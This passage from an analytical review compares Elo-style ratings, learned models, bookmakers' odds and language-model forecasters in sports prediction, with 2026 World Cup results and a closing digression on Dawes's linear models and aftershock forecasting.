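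In Poudel and colleagues' test, a 50% forecast for every match would have had a log loss of 0.693. Elo improved on this by 0.070 and the hybrid by 0.078. Elo therefore achieved about 90% of the hybrid's improvement, even though Elo's constants are round numbers chosen by hand and it uses no ranking information.

Bookmakers set a higher standard. In Clegg and Cartlidge's test, the odds of the bookmaker Pinnacle picked 68.7% of winners and had a Brier score of 0.198, where a coin toss would score 0.25. These are the shares of Pinnacle's improvement that the other forecasts achieved:

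| Forecast | Brier score | Share of Pinnacle's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Elo | 0.217 | 63% |
| Weighted Elo | 0.2142 | 69% |
| Weighted Elo, recalibrated | 0.2130 | 71% |
| Recalibrated Weighted Elo combined with the network | 0.2113 | 74% |

Counting games and correcting overconfidence added eight percentage points to plain Elo's share, and the neural network added another three. In tennis, then, a hand-set rating gets most of what these models can get from past results.

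Poudel and colleagues attribute the limit of about 67% mainly to the sport itself, because a few important points can decide a match. They cite an estimate that 4% to 5% of men's matches go to the player who won fewer points. In the 2019 Wimbledon final, for example, Djokovic won 204 points to Federer's 218 but took the match. This kind of luck limits bookmakers too, so it can't explain why they do better than the models. Bookmakers must be using information that the ratings and rankings leave out.

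## What player, shot and in-game data add

Most of the models so far rated teams and players from their past results. Richer data can describe the value of a squad, every shot in a match, or the position of the ball many times a second. Learned models could have a larger advantage with such data, because no long-established formula like Elo exists for using it.

### Squad market values

Users of the website Transfermarkt estimate what each soccer player would cost to buy. The total value of a squad measures its strength using the judgment of many fans instead of a rating formula. Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, compared squad values with club Elo ratings on matches in the Champions League and Europa League, where clubs from different countries meet.

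Csurilla and Csató fixed both measures before each season, using Elo ratings from 1 September and squad market values from the previous season. They used an ordered probit, a regression for ordered outcomes, to turn the gap between two clubs into probabilities for a win, draw and loss. For market values, the gap was the difference in logarithms, so a €200 million squad has the same advantage over a €100 million squad as a €1 billion squad has over a €500 million one. They had both measures for 1,394 matches from five seasons and tested the forecasts on the 600 matches from the last two, always fitting the models to earlier seasons.

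| Forecast | RPS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Past shares of wins, draws and losses | 0.2307 | 1.029 |
| Elo | 0.1973 | 0.932 |
| Market values | 0.1953 | 0.928 |
| Both in one regression | 0.1954 | 0.926 |
| Average of the two forecasts, fitted weights | 0.1948 | 0.925 |
| Average of the two forecasts, equal weights | 0.1943 | 0.923 |

Elo and market values predicted about equally well. Their scores differed by 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003, and each did better in one of the two test seasons. The equal-weight average beat Elo by 0.003, or two standard errors, but its lead over market values alone could easily be luck. The two measures usually rated the same club as stronger (their correlation was 0.88), so combining them could add little.

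An algorithm chose the weights from only 238 to 476 earlier forecasts and gave market values 35% to 40% of the total. That was too little data to improve on equal weights, the obvious hand-set choice, and the fitted weights did slightly worse.

Csurilla and Csató fixed the measures in advance to help organisers, who have to seed a tournament before it starts. Someone forecasting a match in March could use an Elo rating from March. The squad values were also a season old, so they probably left out the summer's transfers, which don't affect Elo ratings until the new players have played. Up-to-date values might add more. Csurilla and Csató cite a 2018 study by Peeters in which market values forecast better than Elo for national teams, and they think Elo does relatively better for clubs because clubs play many more matches.

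Player ratings are another way to measure a squad. A plus-minus rating credits players with their team's goal difference while they are on the pitch. Since teammates and opponents also affect that difference, a regression estimates every player's contribution at once. The regression usually includes a penalty that pulls the ratings towards the average, because two defenders who always play together have identical records. The forecaster can then average the ratings in each line-up. Csurilla and Csató report that a 2021 study by Arntzen and Hvattum found that Elo and plus-minus ratings forecast about equally well, and that a model with both was better.

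Player ratings need far more data than team ratings because a league has hundreds of players. They are also often tested on few matches. *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players* (2024) tested its ratings on the last 100 matches of one season. Accuracy on 100 matches has a standard error of five percentage points, so such a test can show that player ratings are related to results but not that they improve on Elo.

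### Expected goals

An expected goals (xG) model estimates the probability that a shot becomes a goal. Its inputs usually include the distance and angle to the goal, the type of shot and the pass before it. Adding up the probabilities for all of a team's shots gives its expected goals for the match, which can replace actual goals in a rating.

In *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots*, Anzer and Bauer (2021) used gradient-boosted trees to learn the chance that a shot becomes a goal from 105,627 shots in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. People designed the inputs, which described where the players and the ball were.

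Shots are better than match results for training a model because there are many more of them. At 20 to 30 shots per match, a season of 380 matches produces 380 results but roughly 9,500 shots, about a tenth of which become goals. The same model can also cover every team, since a shot from ten metres is about equally difficult whoever takes it.

With this much data, a flexible algorithm helps. *Beyond Expected Goals* (Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin, 2025) used ball and player positions from three Premier League seasons. A logistic regression that used only the distance to goal had a log loss of 0.356 per shot. Adding the ball's speed, the goalkeeper and the nearest players reduced it to 0.337, and boosted trees with the same inputs reduced it to 0.326. Both improvements were clear, but the added inputs reduced the loss more than the change of algorithm did.

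The choice of algorithm made less difference without data on where the defenders stood. *Expected goals in football* (Mead, O'Hare and McMenemy, 2023) used one season of shots from five leagues, with inputs such as distance, angle and the shooter's market value. Boosted trees scored 0.282 and logistic regression scored 0.286.

Expected goals are also less affected by luck than goals are, because a shot that hits the post counts as much as a similar shot that goes in. When Csurilla and Csató used Elo to forecast the margin of each match, the typical error was 1.71 for goals and 1.18 for expected goals. But the gap between strong and weak clubs was also smaller in expected goals, by about a quarter for the same Elo lead.

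Taking both effects into account, the ratio of explained to unexplained variation was 0.31 for goals and 0.37 for expected goals. So five matches of expected goals contain about as much evidence of a club's strength as six matches of goals. Elo ratings come from results, which might bias this comparison towards goals, but market values give nearly the same ratio. Expected goals' advantage is modest and should matter most early in a season, when few matches have been played.

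Mead and colleagues measured the advantage more directly. They took each team's average over six matches and checked how well it predicted the team's goals in the next six:

| Average over the last six matches | Correlation with goals in the next six |
|---|---|
| Shots | 0.456 |
| Goals | 0.470 |
| xG from the data company StatsBomb | 0.502 |
| Mead and colleagues' own xG | 0.574 |

StatsBomb's xG gives a fairer comparison with goals than Mead and colleagues' model, which also used the team's Elo rating and transfer spending. Their "expected goals" were therefore partly a rating of the team, which must explain some of the model's lead. They also tested all four measures on the result of the next match, but those figures are unreliable because the published results for the Premier League and La Liga are identical to four decimal places, as are those for the Bundesliga and Serie A.

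Most expected goals (xG) models ignore who is shooting. The Conversation's *A brief history of statistics in football* gives the example of a Liverpool match in which Mohamed Salah scored twice from three shots worth a total of 0.67 xG. A team with excellent finishers will keep scoring more than its xG, which may be why strong clubs had a smaller advantage in xG than in goals.

Simple shot counts can help too. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) forecasts results from pre-match predictions of the number of shots and corners. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) adds an estimate of how often each team scores from its shots and reports that this improved forecasts of match results and of whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals.

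### Chances that never became shots

Adding up xG can give absurd totals. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues describe an attack by Orlando City in 2025 with four shots in about four seconds, worth 0.05, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.38. The total is 1.63 goals, although one attack can produce only one. If each figure is the chance of scoring from that shot, the chance that at least one goes in is

1 − 0.95 × 0.48 × 0.32 × 0.62 = 0.91

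Expected goals also leave out dangerous attacks that end without a shot. In a match against Manchester City, Real Madrid's Rodrygo shot from 35 yards, which counted as 0.03 expected goals. Moments later, a cross just missed a teammate in front of the goal but added no expected goals.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues therefore created xG+, which multiplies the chance of a shot in the next second by the chance that it would go in. When they used it to rate teams and forecast their goals, the squared error was 2.84, against 2.90 for ordinary xG. It did better on 70 of 114 matchdays, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. But they fitted the ratings for each matchday to all the other matchdays, including later ones, and didn't compare them with Elo. The test shows that xG+ measures a team's strength slightly better than xG does, but not how much it would improve a real forecast.

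*AI in Bundesliga match analysis* (2025) does include an Elo baseline. It uses expected possession value, the chance that the attacking team will score within ten seconds, which a model estimates from 38 features such as the defenders' pressure and the available passes. Boosted trees then forecast each team's goals from its last three matches, the venue and the league table. One version used possession values and the other xG:

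| Forecast before the match | RPS | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.202 | 55.3% |
| Boosted trees with xG | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Boosted trees with possession value | 0.194 | 58.3% |

The evidence for the apparently large improvement of 0.008 over Elo is weak. The test set was a fifth of the matches, or about 100 to 150. They were chosen at random, so the training data included later matches from the same seasons. In Csurilla and Csató's test, the difference between two forecasts had a standard error of 0.003 on 600 matches, which would be about 0.006 on 150.

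The Elo baseline was also weak. Every club started at 1,500 points in a data set of only three seasons, so Bayern Munich began level with newly promoted teams. The accuracies for Elo and xG, the two lowest, can't both come from the same 150 matches, because they differ by 0.3 percentage points and one more correct pick would raise accuracy by 0.7. The most important inputs to the trees were the venue and the points gap between the teams, neither of which requires tracking data.

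The same study shows how much luck remains even with excellent data. After each match, it simulated the result 10,000 times from the xG of the shots the teams had taken. The most likely simulated result matched the actual result in only 65.6% of matches.

### Win probability during a game

A team's win probability during a game depends on factors such as the score and the time left. American football analysts use it to judge whether a team should punt, kick a field goal or try to keep the ball. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) describes three ways to calculate it, ranging from a hand-made formula to a learned model.

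The statistician Hal Stern published a formula for basketball in 1994. If the home team leads by l points after a fraction t of the game, its chance of winning is

p = Φ( (l + (1 − t)μ) / (σ√(1 − t)) )

Here μ is the home team's advantage over a whole game, σ is the standard deviation of the final margin, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability. If μ is 3 points and σ is 12, the formula gives a home team that leads by five points a 78% chance of winning at half-time and an 83% chance with a quarter of the game left. It has only two constants to fit, but it leaves out information such as who has the ball, and it works poorly near the end of a game.

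A state-space model divides the game into situations and estimates the chance of moving from each one to the next. Simulating many games then gives the win probability. This suits baseball, which has a small number of clear situations. American football has far more complicated rules, and one person told Brill and colleagues that building a simulator for it took eight months.

A learned model avoids this work. An algorithm such as boosted trees finds the pattern in past plays, each labeled with the game's eventual winner. The data is more limited than it looks. One set covering 16 years has 229,635 first-down plays, but they come from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game have the same label. If a team wins after a lucky bounce in the last minute, every earlier play in that game counts as evidence that the team was in a good position.

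Nobody knows the true win probability in a real game, so Brill and colleagues invented a simpler game in which it can be calculated exactly for every situation. The ball starts in the middle of the field, two steps from either end, and each play moves it one step left or right with equal chance. Reaching an end scores a point and returns the ball to the middle. After 56 plays the team with more points wins, and a coin toss settles ties. They simulated datasets of 4,101 games each and fitted boosted trees to estimate win probability from the time, the ball's position and the score.

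Trees trained on 230,000 plays from 4,101 games were about as accurate as they would have been with about 128,000 plays that each came from a separate game, which is 56% as many. Using every play was much better than keeping one per game, because plays from the same game still cover different scores, times and positions. With half as many games, the figure fell from 56% to 31%. Brill and colleagues expect it to be lower in real football, which has many more possible situations.

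They also tested how well the usual methods measure a model's uncertainty. A 90% interval should contain the true probability 90% of the time. To calculate one, they refitted the trees to 101 resampled copies of the data and took the range of the forecasts, leaving out the most extreme at each end.

| What they resampled | Intervals containing the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 points |
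| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 points |
| Games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 points |
| The same, with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 points |

Resampling single plays treats them as independent, which makes the model look much more certain than it is. Resampling games is better but still not good enough. The last method works only because Brill and colleagues chose the 35% by checking the intervals against the true probabilities, which are unknown for real games.

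With an interval 6.3 points wide, a forecast of 60% could easily be 57% or 63%. Two fourth-down options may differ by less than this, so the recommended choice could be wrong.

Knowing the rules of this invented game would make win probability estimates much more precise. A state-space model would need to estimate only one constant, the chance that the ball moves left, and every play is independent evidence about it. With 230,000 plays, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.1 percentage points, which translates to a standard error of about 0.6 points in the win probability at the start of a game. The trees' 6.3-point intervals correspond to an average standard error of about 1.9 points. Real football is more complicated, and Brill and colleagues warn that a state-space model will have its own errors because it has to simplify the game.

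### Rows, results and information

More rows, more independent results and more information about each match improve a data set in different ways. Adding every second and third down to the football data would greatly increase the number of rows but leave the number of results at 4,101.

More independent results help, but they can't supply information that the inputs lack. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) compares forecasts from boosted trees with those from a Glicko rating adapted to soccer. People chose the form of the rating and fitted its constants to data. The trees were trained on about 900,000 of 1.2 million club matches from 252 leagues, using 52 features that came mostly from scores, dates and competitions. On 311,000 later matches, the two approaches were equally accurate overall.

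The rating was much better when clubs from different countries met. Shelopugin and Sirotkin attribute this to their rule of starting each new club at a level suited to its league. Averaging the two kinds of forecast worked better than using either alone, so the trees learned something that the rating lacked. But the trees had no ratings among their inputs, so the study doesn't show how well a hybrid would do.

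Csurilla and Csató improved on Elo by adding market values to models fitted to only about 800 to 1,000 matches. In their review of team sports, Bunker and Susnjak similarly found that choosing good features seemed to matter more than having many matches.

The most detailed data usually covers the fewest matches. Bunker and colleagues note that often only professional teams can get tracking data. The Bundesliga study had it for 918 matches, recorded 25 times a second, which makes roughly 120 million rows. A model that learned to forecast results directly from those rows would still have only 918 results to learn from. Models of shots and possessions have more outcomes to learn from, because each shot or possession has its own. A regression with few constants can then turn the team ratings from these models into match forecasts.

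## Bookmakers' odds as benchmark and as input

In the 2023 soccer contest and in tennis, bookmakers' odds forecast better than the models tested beside them. To compare odds with a model's forecast, we first turn the odds into probabilities. Decimal odds are the amount a winning £1 bet pays back, including the stake. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.500, 0.286 and 0.250, which add up to 1.036. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the extra 0.036 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by 1.036 removes the margin and gives implied probabilities of 48.3%, 27.6% and 24.1%.

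The margin averaged about 5% in the odds that Ding and colleagues collected for the 2026 World Cup. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with each other, it was about 1%, according to *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026).

Simple division treats the margin as proportional across the three results, but bookmakers often take more of it from bets on outsiders. A common correction raises the inverse odds to the same power, chosen so that they sum to 1. Here the power is 1.035, which gives probabilities of 48.8%, 27.4% and 23.8%. The choice of method hardly matters for an even match like this one, but it can matter for a big outsider.

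### Why odds are hard to beat

An Elo rating changes only after a match, while odds can change within minutes of news that a striker is injured. Odds also change in response to bets. If a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a team with a 55% chance of winning, each £1 bet gains 10p on average, and bettors with good models will bet heavily until the bookmaker lowers the odds. The final odds therefore reflect the forecasts of many models, including some that their owners would never publish. The sums can be large; a week before the 2026 World Cup, people had put roughly half a billion dollars into Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, according to RealClearMarkets' *Handicapping Gold Versus Silver In the World Cup* (2026).

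A good rating can predict almost as well as the odds. Bunker and colleagues list an RPS of 0.2020 for the odds on the 206 matches of the 2017 soccer contest. That beats every contest entry, but Pieter Robberechts and Jesse Davis later got 0.2035 from Elo ratings and a regression for ordered outcomes. The league averages scored 0.2255, so Elo achieved 94% of the bookmakers' improvement without any injury data. The odds' score is another reason to doubt the 0.1925 reported for CatBoost with pi-ratings.

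### Odds as an input

Since odds contain so much information, adding them to a model nearly always improves it. Nguyen and Tran tried this on Premier League matches with stacking, in which one model learns how to combine the forecasts of others:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Standard Glicko-2 | 0.1654 |
| Stacked model without odds | 0.1592 |
| Tuned Glicko-2 | 0.1587 |
| Stacked model with odds | 0.1548 |
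| Odds alone | about 0.154 |

Without the odds, the stacked model was slightly worse than the tuned formula. With them, it was no better than the odds alone, so it had mostly learned to reproduce them. The tennis models that used odds had the same problem. Someone who saw only the first and fourth rows might miss the role of the odds and conclude that machine learning beats a rating formula.

A better test of a model that uses odds is whether it predicts better than the odds alone. If it does, its other inputs contain information that the odds don't reflect. A comparison between a learned model and a formula should give the odds to both or to neither.

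Using the odds makes sense for someone who just wants a good forecast, but some matches have no odds yet. Before a World Cup, bookmakers offer odds on each team to win the title but not on every possible semi-final. Zeileis explains how the random-forest forecast for 2026 handled this. The researchers removed the margins from 24 bookmakers' title odds and averaged them. They then searched for the team strengths that reproduced those title chances in simulations of the tournament. This also corrects for the draw, since a team in an easy group has shorter title odds than its strength alone would justify. The resulting strengths became one input to the forest.

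Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews used odds in an even simpler way to win a 2014 Kaggle contest on the US men's college basketball tournament, as they describe in *Building an NCAA Men's Basketball Predictive Model and Quantifying Its Success* (2015). Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams, and the entry with the lowest log loss on the games played won. Lopez and Matthews used logistic regressions to combine the point spread, which is the bookmakers' estimate of the winning margin, with published efficiency ratings, which measure how many points a team scores and concedes per possession. Bookmakers and other analysts had already estimated how strong the teams were, so the regressions only had to turn those estimates into probabilities.

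This simple model beat about 400 other submissions, many of them more complex. Lopez and Matthews then estimated how lucky they had been by simulating the tournament many times. Even under the assumptions most favourable to their forecasts, the entry came first only about 12% of the time and finished in the top ten slightly less than half the time. If all 400 submissions had been equally good, each would have had a 0.25% chance of winning. So the model was probably much better than most of its rivals, but it needed luck to win.

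### Accuracy and profit

A model can be more accurate than the bookmaker and still lose money. At odds of 2.00, a bet makes a profit on average only if the team's chance of winning is above 50%. The implied probability in the example was 48.3%. If the true chance is 49.5% and a model predicts this, its forecast is better than the bookmaker's, but the bet loses 1% of the stake on average.

A less accurate model can also make money, because a bookmaker has to offer odds on every game while a bettor can choose. Someone who knows only that the odds undervalue one kind of team can profit from those games even if they forecast the rest badly. In *Beating the Bookies with Their Own Numbers* (2017), Lisandro Kaunitz and colleagues needed no model of their own. They bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were much more generous than the average of the others, and made a profit over several months of real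 betting until bookmakers restricted their accounts.

Ondřej Hubáček, Gustav Šourek and Filip Železný, the official winners of the 2017 soccer contest, built this idea into the training of a model in *Exploiting Sports-Betting Market Using Machine Learning* (2019). Their neural network forecast basketball games in the National Basketball Association (NBA) from player statistics. Training normally minimises the error of the forecasts, but they also rewarded the network for disagreeing with the bookmaker. For each game, the penalty was

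(f − y)² − c(f − b)²

where f is the forecast, y is 1 for a home win and 0 otherwise, b is the bookmaker's probability, and c sets the size of the reward.

Suppose in past games with similar player statistics, the home side won 55% of the time but the odds implied 50% on average. Ordinary training would produce a forecast of 55%. With c = 0.4, the average penalty is lowest at a forecast of 58.3%. If the home side had won 50% of those games, as the odds implied, the best forecast would be 50%. The reward therefore exaggerates differences between odds and results that recur in the training games. A network can't fit every pattern perfectly, and this penalty pushes it towards fitting the patterns that the odds have missed.

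In simulated betting on the NBA seasons from 2007 to 2014, the method made a cumulative profit. It used a rule from investment theory to divide stakes between games, balancing expected profit against risk. In *Beating the Market with a Bad Predictive Model* (2023), Hubáček and Gustav Šír proved that a bettor can make systematic profits with a model that is less accurate than the market, provided that the market's prices contain biases. Fabian Wunderlich and Daniel Memmert had already concluded in 2020 that betting returns are not a valid measure of a forecast's accuracy.

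In *Machine Learning for Sports Betting* (2024), Conor Walsh and Alok Joshi compared choosing betting models for calibration with choosing them for accuracy. They trained models on several NBA seasons and simulated bets on one more. Models chosen for calibration returned an average of +34.69%, while those chosen for accuracy returned −35.17%. It makes sense that calibration did better, because a bettor needs reliable probabilities, not just the right favourite, to judge whether the odds are generous. But the gap was measured over a single season, so its size is a poor guide to other seasons.

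A well-calibrated model can also lose money. A bettor who gave every home side the same chance of winning, equal to the overall rate of home wins, would keep backing weak home teams at long odds, and lose. Log loss reflects both calibration and how well a model separates strong teams from weak ones, so it seems a safer way to choose a model. A bettor still has to check the chosen model against the odds.

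### The 2026 World Cup

Several forecasters published probabilities for each World Cup match, so their scores can be compared with the market's. The newsletter posts *How Do You Grade a Forecast?* and *How Models Get Better After They’re Wrong* report running Brier scores during the group stage. A forecast that gave each result a one-third chance would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | After 31 matches | After 65 matches |
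|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.573 | 0.511 |
| Kalshi | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| Dimers | 0.571 | 0.512 |
| Opta | 0.571 | 0.515 |
| PELE | 0.596 | 0.519 |
| Classic | 0.615 | 0.558 |

PELE is Silver Bulletin's expert-built Elo system. Classic, the newsletter's own model, uses only past results and Elo ratings. According to Silver and George in *2026 World Cup Predictions* (2026), PELE also uses players' market values and adjusts each team's rating for injuries and unexpected absences from the squad. It gives each country its own home advantage too. This extra information probably explains much of PELE's lead over Classic, though the two systems differ in other ways.

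The top five are too close to rank. When Cape Verde drew 0–0 with Spain, the market's probability for a draw was 7% and PELE's was 11%, so the market scored 1.66 and PELE 1.55 (lower is better). PELE's total deficit after 65 matches is only about five times that difference.

Classic's gap is larger. A likely reason, according to the newsletter, is that Classic gave clear favourites an average of only 71%, against the market's 76%, because past results alone couldn't show which favourites were safest. Classic had matched or beaten the market in the group stages of 2010 and 2014, but in 2022 and 2026 it was 0.05 to 0.06 behind. This explanation needs caution, because a week earlier, after 31 matches, the same newsletter had concluded that Classic's probabilities for favourites were too high, not too low. Teams it put at about 76% had won only half their games.

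*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) reports that closing odds, the last ones before kickoff, had a Brier score of 0.498 over the whole tournament. The forecasting site uanalyse reports 0.533 for its own model, which picked 62 of the 104 results correctly.

Forecasts of the champion are much harder to judge, because a single tournament can't show whether the model or the odds were better. The random-forest forecast made Spain the favourite at 14.5%, ahead of England and France at 12.4% each, and Spain won. But the odds were closer on the two teams where the forecast disagreed with them. It ranked Germany fourth, when many bookmakers had Germany seventh, and Germany went out on penalties. It also rated Argentina lower than the bookmakers did, and Argentina reached the final.

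### Language models as forecasters and bettors

Ding and colleagues' four AI assistants could search the web, and for each match they had to either place a virtual bet of up to $100 or decline to bet. Their probabilities followed the market's very closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In the table below, a bet against the market is a bet on any outcome other than the market's favourite.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Share of bets against the market | Return on stakes |
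|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 58% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 5% | +10.3% |
| Market, or $100 on every favourite | 0.4688 | 0% | +10.0% |

No assistant beat the market's Brier score, but Grok and Claude had very slightly better log losses than the market, so the best assistants forecast about as well as the market did. The odds were mostly opening prices from one bookmaker, which are a weaker benchmark than closing odds.

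The betting returns are weak evidence of skill. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so simply backing every favourite made a 10% profit, and luck alone gives that figure a standard error of about seven percentage points. Grok did no better than this rule. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but still bet against it more than half the time, and those bets lost 24%. Claude had no equivalent of the check in Hubáček and colleagues' method, which rewards disagreement with the market only where past results support it.

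Schröder and colleagues ran a larger experiment with seven language models. Each model forecast every match under 12 conditions, with or without web search, at three different times and with two kinds of prompt, which gave 8,736 forecasts in all. For forecasts made a day before kickoff, the models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

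Web search helped more than the choice of model. It improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512, although the models used it in only 84.5% of the forecasts where it was available. Forecasting two hours before kickoff instead of 24 improved the score by another 0.002. With web search and a two-hour lead, Gemini scored 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds.

That tie doesn't show that a language model can match the market on its own, because Gemini was the best of seven, which involves some luck, and the models could look up the odds. Their explanations mentioned betting markets 60 percentage points more often when they had web access. For a language model with a search tool, odds are an input, as they were for the stacked model. The scores without web access are a better measure of how well the models predict on their own. They averaged 0.535, which is about the same as uanalyse's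 score and 78% of the way from the score for equal probabilities to the score for the closing odds.

The two studies' scores for the market, 0.469 and 0.498, are surprisingly far apart for the same 104 matches. Both studies reportedly used the result after 90 minutes. One possible explanation is that Ding and colleagues, who worked from final scores in their transcripts, counted some extra-time wins as ordinary wins, which would make the favourites look more successful. Each forecaster should therefore be compared only with the odds in the same study.

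Combining several language models adds little because they make the same mistakes. In Schröder and colleagues' test, the probabilities from different models had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging all seven improved on a typical model by only 0.005.

In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) tried to create more variety by giving different jobs to copies of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A statistics agent estimated each team's expected goals and used the Poisson formula to find likely scores. A news agent looked for injuries, tactics and press conferences. A third agent criticised their forecasts, and a fourth made the final forecast. The researchers instructed the agents to ignore betting odds but did not technically prevent them from finding any.

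Each forecaster named three possible scores for each of the last 56 matches. The news agent included the right score 23 times, the statistics agent 20 times and the final agent 18 times. The three most likely scores according to the odds also included the right one 23 times. For the single most likely score, the odds were right 11 times, the news and statistics agents 7 times each, and a fixed list of common soccer scores that ignored the teams 8 times.

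On the study's main measure, the news agent narrowly beat the odds, 1.066 to 1.033. The measure multiplies the points for each right or nearly right predicted score by its stated probability, so it rewards higher probabilities even if they aren't justified. The news agent's three predicted scores had a total probability of 38.6% on average, compared with 35.9% for the odds. The odds earned slightly more points per unit of probability, so the result doesn't show that reading the news beats the market.

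*WorldCupArena* (2026) also compared forecasts that models made from a shared package of evidence with forecasts they made after searching the web themselves. According to Varghese and colleagues' summary of the results for 13 systems, the best system was slightly more accurate than the market and human forecasters, and web search did not reliably improve the forecasts. This differs from Schröder and colleagues' result, possibly because their models without web access had no evidence package to use instead.

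In a different test, Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, had ten assistants predict every group match and the full knockout bracket before the first game. The assistants picked between 42 and 46 of the 72 group results correctly, while the market favourites in Ding and colleagues' data won 48. Only GPT-5.5 Thinking chose Spain as champion, and it won the contest on points, although none of the other nine had picked fewer group results correctly.

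The ranking depended almost entirely on knockout points, and two assistants got none. A complete bracket can't score zero under these rules, because any 32 of the 48 teams include at least 16 of the 32 that advanced, and each of those earns two points. So those two brackets were probably missing or unreadable, and the ranking partly measures whether an assistant returned its answer in the right format.

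### Why the matches must be new

All these tests used matches that hadn't been played when the models made their forecasts. This ruled out forecasting from memorized results, which GPT-5.4 apparently did in *KellyBench*. Even a few memorized results would ruin the comparison. If a model had memorized one result in ten, forecast those with certainty, and forecast the others as well as the closing odds, its Brier score at this World Cup would have been 0.9 × 0.498 = 0.448, far better than the market's 0.498.

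Schröder and colleagues point out that a language model can't reliably ignore information from after a match, even when told to predict as if it were the day before. An Elo system that processes results in order uses only earlier results, so a test on old matches would favour the language model.

Choosing matches played after the training data ends prevents this, but a model with web search can still find a report of a finished match. Researchers therefore have to collect the forecasts before kickoff and keep a dated record of them. Varghese and colleagues posted theirs in a public log before each match. Models trained on data from after July 2026 may have seen the results of the 2026 World Cup, so each new generation of models needs new matches. Schröder and colleagues plan to continue their test in the Premier League and the Bundesliga.

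## The same choice in other forecasting tasks

Psychologists, seismologists, businesses, weather centres and chess programmers have tried to replace hand-made rules with learned ones. Chess programmers eventually deleted their formula, while seismologists still rely on theirs. In each field, the number of independent cases matters more than the number of rows in the data, and there can be far more rows than independent cases.

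### Grades and diagnoses

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of how well experts predict outcomes such as students' grades. He concluded that a weighted sum of the same facts, with weights fitted to past cases, predicts better than the experts do. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even badly chosen weights usually beat the experts.

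The table shows the correlation between forecasts and outcomes for three groups of people. For the random weights, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan decided only whether each input should count for or against, then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. The fitted weights come from regressions tested on people not used to fit them.

| Outcome | People | Inputs | Average expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
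|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of psychology students | 90 | 10 | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The 0.19 in the last row is the least certain figure because the admissions committee had rated only 23 of the 111 students on a comparable scale. The results for the other experts, 29 clinical psychologists and two groups of graduate students, are based on more cases.

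A small example shows why the weights matter so little. Take two inputs, X and Y, on the same scale and with a correlation of r, and suppose that the best forecast is 2X + Y. The correlation between this forecast and the equal-weight version, X + Y, is

(3 + 3r) / √((5 + 4r)(2 + 2r))

If r is 0.5, this equals 0.98. So if the best rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, equal weights give a correlation of 0.49. This falls to 0.47 with unrelated inputs and 0.43 with r = −0.5. Getting a sign wrong does much more damage. With r = 0.5, X − Y would have a correlation of only 0.09 with the outcome.

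Fitted weights add some error because they partly reflect luck in the sample. If we scale the outcome to have a variance of 1, fitting p weights to n people adds roughly pσ²/n to the average squared error on new people, where σ² is the variance that even the best weights leave unexplained. For the 861 patients, fitting adds 11 × 0.79/861, or 0.01, while using equal weights instead of the best ones adds about 0.10, so fitting is clearly better. For the 90 students, fitting adds about 0.07 and equal weights add about 0.05, so the two should do about equally well, as they did. The choice between Elo and a more flexible rating depends on the same two sources of error, regret and misspecification error.

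Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per input before they beat equal ones. The patient data had 78 cases per input, and the data on students' grades had only nine. Csurilla and Csató had more cases than the rule requires when they combined Elo with market values, but equal weights still did slightly better, probably because the two inputs were closely related.

Experts are still needed to choose the inputs and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the inputs. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival.

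### Earthquake aftershocks

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published a neural network that forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the surrounding area into cells and had the network estimate whether each cell would contain at least one aftershock. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard formula based on changes in stress along faults. Nature reported the result under the headline "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

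The network had six layers of 50 units and 13,451 constants. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched its AUC with a logistic regression that had two constants and one input, the sum of the absolute stress components. They then replaced stress, which seismologists have to estimate from uncertain assumptions, with two more directly measured quantities. These were the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d along it, both in metres:

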